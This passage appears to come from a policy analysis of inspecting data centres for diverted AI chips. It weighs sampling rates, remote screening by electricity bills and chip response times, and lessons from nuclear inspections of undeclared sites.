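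Even if an inspectorate could rule out thin diversion, it shouldn't cut its checks to one per facility. The one-check round has only a 59% chance of finding the five-facility pattern, which would need just a few cooperative managers.

Concentrated diversion also has practical limits, because an empty data centre uses little electricity, has no customers and looks wrong to anyone who walks in. The inspectorate can check for this without more visits, for example by asking every facility for its electricity bills or measuring how quickly its chips respond to a signal. If such a remote screen independently caught half of all emptied facilities, the six-check round's probability of detecting diversion at two emptied facilities would rise from 62% to about 90%. Inspectors would have to visit 61 more facilities to achieve the same result through visits alone.

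A determined diverter might then stop taking declared chips and try to keep new ones off the register. Nuclear inspectors have had this problem. Baker found that an early inspection system focused on declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect secret ones, and Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons while under inspection. In response, states greatly strengthened the system, including its means of finding undeclared sites.
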